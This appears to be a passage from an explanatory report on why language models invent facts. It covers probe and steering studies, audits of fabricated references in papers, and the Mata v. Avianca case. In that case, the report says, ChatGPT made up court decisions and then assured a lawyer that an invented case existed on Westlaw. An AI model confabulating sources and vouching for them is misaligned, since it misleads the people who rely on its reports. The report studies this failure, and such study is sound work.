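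The probe did worse on 245 sentences written by OPT. Its accuracy was 64% at best, with an AUROC of 0.77, and the last layers now worked better than the middle ones. Servedio and colleagues built harder tests, using false sentences to which the model assigned a high probability and answers it had generated. They concluded that the earlier findings hold only partly and that text written by models is still hard to classify with probes.

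Results also vary by task. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) improved error detection by reading the hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer. But their probes generalized only to tasks requiring similar skills, which is evidence against a single direction for truth. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a general direction in a chat version of Gemma and found one that separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. That direction is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

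### Errors built on real associations

These mixed results may arise because hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is using a stored association, which can produce false statements as well as true ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama and Chicago. The two names often occur together in training text because Obama lived and worked there. The association helps a model write true sentences about his career, but it can also lead the model to claim that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. For an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, the model may have no association to use, so it writes a plausible city such as Portland.

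Cheang and colleagues tested the idea on the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model completed 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the computation and measured how far the model's probabilities changed from $P$ to $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

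$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

This measure is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. The researchers called an error associated if blocking the name changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's totals were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

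Next, they tested how well several detectors could tell each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
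| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five detectors worked well for unassociated errors. For associated errors, the best was mediocre, and the answer's probability was no better than chance. In Mistral, the hidden state at the last token scored 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Comparing five sampled answers to each prompt gave scores of about 0.62 and 0.84, respectively. Page views contain nothing from inside the model, but they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did, so much of what a probe detects could be that the person is obscure.

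Associated errors are hard to detect, probably because their hidden states are scattered among those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. By layer 25, unassociated errors had an average similarity of about 0.5, because little information had arrived from the name and the hidden states mostly reflected the wording the prompts shared. Correct answers and associated errors both averaged about 0.2, because each hidden state had taken on information about a particular person. A probe can therefore learn to recognize unassociated errors, which cluster together.

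Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors in the whole test, but they are more common for well-known people. In the group with the most page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. At one setting, a probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. At those rates, in 100 answers about well-known people, the probe would flag about 8 of the 14 associated errors and 17 of the 52 correct answers.

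The researchers also trained the base models to refuse when they would otherwise give a wrong answer, using 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers that the models should keep giving. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new prompts that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of prompts it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had produced associated errors.

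Some of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They sorted errors by how much the name influenced them, so hidden states that carry information from the name were bound to differ between the groups. They acknowledge this for their attention measurements, and point out that directly disturbing the hidden states at the name and at the last token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. The definition doesn't explain why associated errors look so much like correct answers. All of the prompts asked for a single fact, so the percentages might be different for full documents.

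### What a probe may be measuring instead of truth

A probe can also predict errors from the difficulty of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared how well hidden states and simple features of the prompt, such as its category, predict whether an answer will be correct. The hidden states improved predictions by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse than the prompt features on obscure items.

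The paper's proposed explanation is that the model itself settles whether to decline a question or make up an answer, so its hidden states must encode that choice. The model need not represent whether the answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. Ravfogel and colleagues' work on truth encodings gives one reason why a model might represent it anyway: the truth of earlier statements can help predict later ones. But such a signal would mainly describe the document so far, and would be least useful for a new detail that the model has no information about.

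Much of what a probe detects is also present in the output probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The remainder depended on the model's design and training, and Carmichael could not recover it from the output alone. Hidden states therefore add some information to the output probabilities, but raw probe scores overstate how much.

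If a model's hidden states contained a private record of what it has stored, they should predict its errors better than another model's hidden states do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Some probes used the model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model processing the same question.

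On the full question sets, the other models' hidden states usually worked about as well as a model's own. This could be because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On such factual questions, a model's own hidden states had a small but consistent advantage, which appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. When the comparison also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. There was no advantage for mathematics.

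The small advantage suggests that the hidden states contain some private information about whether a model can retrieve a fact. Much of the rest of the probes' accuracy comes from the model's familiarity with the subject of the question. When the researchers reduced the factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy, even though the remaining words didn't show what was being asked. A probe that relies on familiarity would have trouble telling a question about Obama's birthplace from one about his career.

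### Pushing on the familiarity direction

Ferrando and colleagues' steering results seem to show that the familiarity signal controls what the model writes, but their push was about twice as large as the hidden state itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the values that occur in normal use have the same effect. They reproduced the strong steering in the same 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. But when they set the unfamiliar-name direction to values within its natural range, the model's tendency to decline questions barely changed. It rose only when they pushed the direction beyond that range.

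They also paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the direction's value from one to the other. This transferred only a small fraction of the usual difference in how often the model declined. To check that the tests could detect an effect, they repeated the tests with a direction for refusing instructions, which did have an effect at natural values. The unfamiliar-name direction therefore tracks whether a name is unfamiliar and can force a refusal when pushed hard enough, but it seems to play little part in the model's ordinary operation.

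The model might still carry information about familiarity in other directions. Che and Li also tested the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, inserting this difference had a strong effect on abstention, and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect. Removing one part of the network may change little if other parts carry the same information.

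The size of the effect varied in other steering experiments. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), pushing a model's activations for unknown and made-up names toward "familiar" reduced its refusal rate in Polish from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies instead. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on, but pushing along it barely changed the output and, if anything, made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the prominent name into the output and overwhelms the signal. The same gap between detecting and steering appeared in four models and was present before instruction tuning, so it seems to arise in pretraining.

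Even if a signal strongly influenced a base model, the model would not necessarily admit ignorance, since published biographies rarely do. Ferrando and colleagues found a different possible effect. Certain parts of the network look up facts by attending to the name, and they attend less to an unfamiliar one. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction reduced this attention further. The model would then rely more on what is typical of such documents and give a common town as the painter's birthplace, without warning that it has no information. The caution about large pushes applies here too.

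### Right answers that lose at the last step

The right answer can also be present in a model's middle layers without reaching the output. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 trivia questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, six of them base models. They studied the questions where the first token of the right answer did not get the highest score. To the hidden state at each middle layer, they applied the calculation that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored above those of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces.

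By this measure, the right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model. A corrected version of the logit lens gave 33% to 43%, and a trained probe gave 27% to 31%. A control probe trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, so some of the apparent readings are accidental. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

At the last step, the model computes a score for each token, and the probability of a token is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Suppose the painter's true birthplace, Leeds, gets a score of 4.0 and Hull gets 4.6. Hull is then $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, times as probable, and a program that always takes the most probable token will write Hull. This happens even if Leeds scored above every other town in an earlier layer, because the probabilities are computed from the final scores.

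Ruscio and Thompson raised the final support for the right answer to the level typical of questions the same model got right. This made the first token of the right answer the model's top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for a random change of the same size. In Qwen3, a later family of base models, the figure ranged from 47% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. The edit requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could use it to correct a document. It also worked no better when the answer had been readable in the middle layers. Among failures that had started about equally far from success, it worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often when the answer was readable with the logit lens.

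Some wrong answers have an advantage unrelated to the question. In 67% to 82% of failures, the winning token scored higher on average across all the questions than the right one, and common tokens tended to have higher averages. But removing the part of the hidden state linked to token frequency recovered the right token in only 2% to 5% of failures, and the right answer usually lacked support of its own.

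For some questions, a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. Copying a late hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one recovered the first token of the right answer in 56% to 89% of these cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. These figures come from only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but they show that a base model can have a fact stored and still invent an answer, depending on the prompt's format.

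Even when the edit produced the right first token, the rest of the answer was often wrong. The models gave a fully correct answer in only 30% to 38% of the original failures. A first token such as "San" fits both San Francisco and San Diego, so the model can still complete it with the wrong city.

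## Invented citations and why their format hides them

The format of a bibliographic reference is easier for a language model to learn than the details, because reference lists repeat the same sequence of authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages, while the details differ for every work. Niimi found that a model can get a paper's title right and still get most of the other fields wrong.

Readers take these details as a sign that someone looked the work up, because being precise usually takes people effort. A person who writes "35(5), 3627–3635" has normally had the article or a record of it open, while "some studies suggest" can come from a vague memory. For a model, the page range is a few more tokens, and each takes the same computation as a token of the vague phrase. The numbers can even be consistent with each other, since a model trained on many articles of about ten pages will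 tend to generate a last page about ten pages after the first.

That page range comes from a false reference in a published paper, one of a hundred such references that Ansari (2026) classified in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*.

### A real reference beside an invented one

GPT-4.1 wrote both of the following references in Niimi's study. Both concern neural networks for tabular data, meaning data arranged in rows and columns.

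| Field | Gorishniy reference | Kossen reference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Y. Gorishniy, I. Rubachev, V. Khrulkov, A. Babenko | J. Kossen, P. Probst, R. T. Schirrmeister, B. Bischl |
| Year | 2021 | 2023 |
| Title | Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data | Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data |
| Published in | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems | IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems |
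| Volume and pages | 34, 18932–18943 | Not given |

The Gorishniy paper exists, and the model got every detail right. Niimi found no paper that matches the Kossen reference. A reader could excuse its missing volume and page numbers, because journals often publish articles online before assigning them to an issue. A reader who knows the field might find the reference more convincing, because Jannik Kossen did lead a 2021 paper on self-attention that was largely about tabular data. If anything, the page numbers in the Gorishniy reference look stranger, since few people expect a volume to run past page 18,000.

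Real and invented references do differ statistically across thousands of examples. Naser trained classifiers on 27 features of the text alone, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.876 and averaged 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the references he could verify and 5% of the rest.

This is a real trace in the text, but it is weak evidence about any single reference. The classifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for calling every reference real. For references from one model, Kimi K2.5, the AUROC fell to 0.672. Some of the signal may also come from the labels, because Naser's verification score depended partly on the authors and the year.

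### Why models invent references to begin with

Kalai and Vempala's bound does not explain why models invent article titles, since few titles appear only once in the training data. But a model with limited capacity may still fail to store an obscure paper that appears there only a few times.

Naser's results fit this explanation. The share of references he could not verify was 26.6% in language processing and AI, whose papers are mostly free online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals. The share was also higher when the request was for recent papers (74.1%) than for seminal ones (55.0%). Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some came out after the models' training data ends.

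The prompt can also call for a source that does not exist. Human authors usually have a source before they add a citation, so in published text an opening bracket after a claim nearly always begins a reference to a real work. A base model learns to write the claim and the bracket, and then has to fill in a name and a year even if nobody has studied the question. The most likely continuation is a reference to the paper one would expect to exist.

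Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, examined 36 academic-style documents from four post-trained systems and found more invalid references when citation requirements were stricter. When prompts had no such requirements, the systems more often wrote unsupported claims, which are harder to check than references.

Naser found no invented references in 3,030 responses for which the models had been told not to cite anything. Naser concluded that models invent references only when asked for them, but the result mostly shows that post-trained models can follow an instruction not to cite. A base model will write a reference list whenever the document seems to call for one.

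### What the audits measured

Naser's audit covered 69,557 references from ten post-trained models, mostly small or mid-sized, working without search. By his main measure, the fabrication rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Between generations, the rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% for OpenAI's small model but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% for Anthropic's.

These rates depend heavily on the definition of a match. Naser compared each reference with three databases and counted it as real if it scored at least 80 out of 100. With a threshold of 65, the rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%. The lower threshold seems to better identify which works exist, because an automated web search confirmed 71 of 75 sampled references that scored between 65 and 80. Many of the references below 80 were garbled versions of real papers, since only 6.0% had no detectable resemblance to an indexed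 publication.

The rates are also too low as a measure of how often the models fail when citing from memory, because some requests gave them a list of papers to choose from. This probably explains why the overall failure rate on the stricter test, 41.7%, is lower than the rate for either recent or seminal papers.

Naser could match only 16.5% of the titles that a single model gave, but 87.4% of those that two models gave. When several models produce the same unverifiable reference, the databases may lack the work, or the models may have learned the same error from the same text. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one nonexistent work to papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a false reference can get an entry that later authors copy. A reference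 that several models give is therefore probably in their training data, but this is weaker evidence that the work exists than a copy of the paper.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested how instructions affect the result. They gave four post-trained models 144 questions from six fields and asked for a paragraph with references, again without search. Each question came in five versions: a plain request, one limited to certain publication years, one for a literature survey, one that told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents, and one that combined all of these conditions. The models wrote 17,443 references, and a program compared each with candidates from two databases:

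$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement on title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. The program classified a reference as real if it scored at least 0.85, fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and unresolved if it scored in between. For example, a reference with the title and year of a real paper but entirely wrong authors and venue scores 0.75.

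Limiting the publication years did the most damage of any single condition.

| Model | Works that exist, plain request | Works that exist, limited years | References outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

The models almost always gave a year in the permitted range, but most of the works they cited could not be found. The best result in the study was 47.5%, for Claude Sonnet on the survey request. A program that checked only the format and dates would have passed nearly all of the references.

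Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and the request. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real. They could not tell whether the other 15 were real, even with Google Scholar and a computer science index. So a reference that borrows enough from real works can remain doubtful after a search.

None of these audits tested a base model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) write in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that earlier studies tested "base models", but they mean models without web search. The closest evidence is Smith and colleagues' result for the base version of the largest Llama 3.1 model. That is one model in one study, so we don't know whether base models in general invent references more or less often than assistants do.

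The newest assistants now invent almost no references to nonexistent works, according to a Stanford study that Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. In November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* suggested that such references "may be a thing of the past". The false references already in print remain, and more may appear as papers written with older models are published.

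### False references in published papers

The hundred references that Ansari classified come from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading AI conferences. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had scanned 4,841 of the papers and found false references in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. Most of the affected papers had one or two false references, but one paper, about measuring uncertainty in language models, had thirteen.

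Ansari judged that 66 of the references had nothing in common with any real work and that 27 mixed real and invented details. The contrast with Naser's 6.0% is largely due to selection. GPTZero looked for references that searches could not verify, whereas Naser also counted slightly garbled ones. Ansari also reports that every reference failed in more than one way. This follows from the method, which assigned each one a primary and a secondary type of failure.

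Some of the false references included a working link. One cited an invented paper on few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples, but gave the identifier of a well-known survey of prompting methods on the preprint server arXiv. A reviewer who followed the link would have found a real paper on a related subject, and would have had to compare the titles to notice the problem.

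Format doesn't explain every failure to catch an invented citation, though. One published reference listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that a link would follow. Anyone who read it would have noticed the problem, so reviewers evidently don't read every entry in a reference list.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conference series, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one. These are minimum figures, because the researchers looked mainly at references to papers from the same conferences or arXiv, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

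Their results also show why automatic flags need checking. A program flagged 2,950 papers in which at least one cited title had no close match in the databases, but only 295 turned out to contain a false reference. Many of the other flags came from errors in reading the PDF files. Sakai and colleagues also warn against assuming that an affected paper's authors used a language model, since they may have copied the reference from a search engine or reference manager.

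Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of false references without judging each one. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real titles. Some references failed to match even before language models were widely used, because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate. This gave an estimated 146,932 false references in 2025 across four large archives. By August of that year, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of mostly social science preprints.

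The invented references tended to credit prominent people. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues could link a name to a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. We would expect this if a model fills the author field with names it has often seen in that area of research. For example, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a false reference credited to four prominent scholars who wrote no paper together that year.

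The people named in a false reference are well placed to notice it. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognize the cited work, though its title resembled that of one of his preprints. Even when someone notices an error, the journal may not correct it. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that a November 2025 paper credited one of the site's cofounders with a nonexistent article in *Nature*, and that the journal that published the paper had not corrected it a year later.

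Maxim Topaz of Columbia University was writing a commentary when an AI tool added a false reference to it. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked the references himself and missed it, and that a journal editor caught it. His team then screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

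Topaz's figures are far lower than those of Zhao, Wang and colleagues. Even in early 2026, his team found about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.015% of the references it checked. That is about a twentieth of Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimate for the same archive. One reason is that Topaz's team excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains. A nonexistent work has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references may contain many of the false ones. The higher estimate could also include some real sources that the indexes lack. But both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

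Existing checks stop only some invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them get past arXiv's moderators, and that 85.3% of those in biology preprints remain in the journal version. In 2026 arXiv threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

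### When a false reference enters the training data

Published papers become training text for later models, which can then memorize any invented references in them. If enough papers repeat the same false reference, a base model will give it a high probability and produce it in sample after sample. Tests that rely on consistent answers would then wrongly classify it as real.

Ansari suggests that a model learned one false reference from the first version of a preprint and reproduced it in a later NeurIPS paper. The reference, to a computer vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d", appears word for word in both, though the preprint's authors later corrected it. But the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from the preprint themselves, or both groups could have used the same model. Deciding between these explanations would require access to the model's training data. No one has yet measured how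 often models pick up false references this way.

### How citations affect models as readers

Language models also read references, for example when they summarize or check a text. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested whether a citation changes how a model judges a claim. They took 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them false, and paired them with real or fabricated citations. Seven post-trained models responded to the claims with and without citations, though four of them received only a smaller sample. Another model judged whether each response was wrong.

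Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim increased the error rate in all seven models, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. Real citations also increased it in six of them, though one might expect a citation to make a model more likely to believe a claim.

For false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors by up to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They increased errors by up to 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made no clear difference in DeepSeek V3.2.

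Khurana and colleagues describe the effect on true claims as a response to authority. A general suspicion of cited claims fits the Llama, Claude and GPT results better, because a model that rejected cited claims more often would do worse on true claims and better on false ones. These three models also had the largest increases in errors on true claims. Suspicion doesn't explain the results for Gemma and Phi-4, which judged both true and false claims less accurately when a citation was added.

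The prestige of the journal named in a made-up citation made no consistent difference to the citation's effect. The effect on true claims was largest for general knowledge, where some models were wrong more than 70% of the time. Many of the citations for those claims came from unrelated fields, and some answers counted as wrong may only have pointed out the mismatch. For example, if a model replied that a medical journal had not reported some fact about a film, the model used to judge the responses could have counted this as denying the fact. The judging model also could not look up the sources, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample of 1,500 responses.

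## Invented court rulings

A language model can invent a document as well as the citation to it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, asked for copies, they filed texts that ChatGPT had written. Castel compared several of those texts with real court records. His findings, in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), let readers separate the true details in an invented ruling from the false ones.

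### From case names to filed decisions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

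He first asked ChatGPT for an argument, and it gave a general one without any cases. He then asked for "specific holdings in federal cases" and typed "show me more cases". These requests presupposed that such cases existed. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signs and files a brief that quotes the cases. Schwartz has seen only ChatGPT's excerpts. |
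| March 15 | Avianca's lawyers reply that they can't find most of the cases. |
| April 11–12 | Castel orders LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. |
| April 25 | LoDuca files texts for eight of them, six of which ChatGPT had written. |
| May 4 | Castel orders LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. |
| May 25 | Schwartz admits that the invented cases came from ChatGPT. |
| June 22 | Castel fines the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. |

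The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes Schwartz asking ChatGPT for the court's opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases. ChatGPT's reply began with "Certainly!" The software developer Simon Willison pieced together the sequence of events from the court docket. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), he concluded that the lawyers had gone back to ChatGPT for the opinions after the court asked for them.

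LoDuca told the court that he could not locate the ninth decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which he described as a case cited in "Varghese". No case with that citation existed outside "Varghese", which was itself invented.

Schwartz had looked for "Varghese" on a free website and couldn't find it. He testified that he had still thought ChatGPT must have found it somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." When he eventually asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases.

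### The "Varghese" opinion

The filed text looks like a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter.

| Part of the opinion | What ChatGPT wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit | Real |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | Real, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit |
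| Docket number | 18-13694 | Real, but assigned to an unrelated case |
| Citation | 925 F.3d 1339 | Correct form, but it leads to a 2019 decision of a different court |
| Legal subject | The Montreal Convention and the pause on lawsuits during bankruptcy | Both real |
| Plaintiff | Varghese | No party of that name in the court's electronic records, which begin in 2010 |
| Facts and reasoning | A passenger's dispute with the airline | Invented |
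| Earlier cases cited | At least twelve | Six don't exist as cited, and six are real but don't support the text |

Even the judge from the wrong court is a plausible detail, since federal appeals judges sometimes sit on other courts as visitors. The facts and reasoning were much less convincing. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish" and listed these problems:

- The plaintiff changes. At first Susan Varghese is suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. Then the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York.
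- Anish Varghese files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing in the lower court. Later he is in Chapter 13 bankruptcy, a different procedure, and the text doesn't explain the change.
- The airline files for bankruptcy as well, in China.
- Arbitration comes up abruptly in the account of the earlier proceedings.
- Many quotation marks have no partner, and the opinion stops without a conclusion.

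A death claim, an overbooked flight and a bankruptcy could each appear in a ruling about an airline. ChatGPT produced passages that each sound like part of a ruling but together don't describe one coherent dispute. GPT-2 was similarly inconsistent when it described unicorns with one horn and then gave them four in the next sentence.

The citations inside the opinion are more orderly. Castel looked up what the law reports contain at the six citations that don't exist as given. He gives the date of the real decision for five of them, and the year matches the one ChatGPT wrote in all five. The court matches for four of the six. The model had apparently learned which volumes go with which years and courts, just as GPT-4.1 gave the right conference volume for a paper that never appeared at that conference.

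The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman* in 1996, and its citation is 516 U.S. 217. "Varghese" cites it as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision at 516 F.3d 1237, with the right name and volume number but the wrong court, year, series and page. The real case concerned damages after a death and did not discuss bankruptcy. "Varghese" also cites a real bankruptcy case, *In re BDC 56 LLC*, to volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter, when it is in volume 330 of the Federal Reporter.

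Two other invented decisions show that some errors are easier to spot than others. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent, so a careful reader could reject it without looking anything up. The two-paragraph "Miller v. United Airlines" concerns a real 1991 crash and dates United's bankruptcy filing to December 4, 1992. To spot an error in it, a reader has to know that United filed in 2002, or that the plane was on a domestic flight, which the treaty in the text would not cover.

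Castel thought anyone who read the first passages of "Varghese" would have noticed that it made no sense. LoDuca testified that he had checked the original brief only for flow and grammar. Schwartz said he had trusted the cases because they had captions, judges from the right places, detailed facts and authentic-sounding analysis. Most of these are part of the format of a ruling, and format is what a model learns most easily.

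### What the case can say about base models

ChatGPT had already gone through post-training by 2023, so *Mata* is evidence about an assistant rather than a base model. Post-training had taught it to comply with a request like "show me more cases", whereas a base model might have continued the text with another request. ChatGPT's assurance that "Varghese" was real is also typical of an assistant in a dialogue.

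The opinion itself looks more like the product of pretraining. Given a caption, a docket number and a panel of judges, a base model would probably also write a ruling and fill in the parties, facts and precedents. But the court record contains no comparison with a base model, and a single case isn't enough to tell how often either kind of model invents a decision or how much post-training contributed.

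### Why courts are exposed

Court decisions follow an even stricter format than academic references, and citing one can do more to settle an argument. A lawyer who cites a binding decision has largely made the argument, because lower courts must follow it, while a scientist who cites a paper may still have to defend its result. Even a decision from another region, as "Varghese" would have been for a New York court, can persuade a judge. Federal rules require lawyers to rely on "existing law" or a reasonable argument for changing it, and Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law.

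Many real decisions are also obscure. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that checks citations against its collection of more than 18 million. No lawyer could know more than a small fraction of these. Some decisions are unpublished or available only by subscription, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. Schwartz drew the wrong conclusion from his failed search, but his reasoning would often have been right for a real case.

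Disproving a citation takes much longer than generating one. Above the Law (2023) reported that Avianca's lawyers specialized in aviation law and could tell that the cases weren't real, but most opponents don't have that advantage. In a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misquoted its authorities or cited ones that were unsuitable or didn't support the argument, while the opposing side had flagged one false quotation. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

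Invented cases can spread even while people try to remove them. In their first brief on sanctions, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities, then corrected the mistake themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the warnings that legal databases now attach to real decisions that mention invented cases.

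### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His total was 116 when Willison (2025) wrote about it in May 2025. It had reached 2,184 by October 10, 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill, and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

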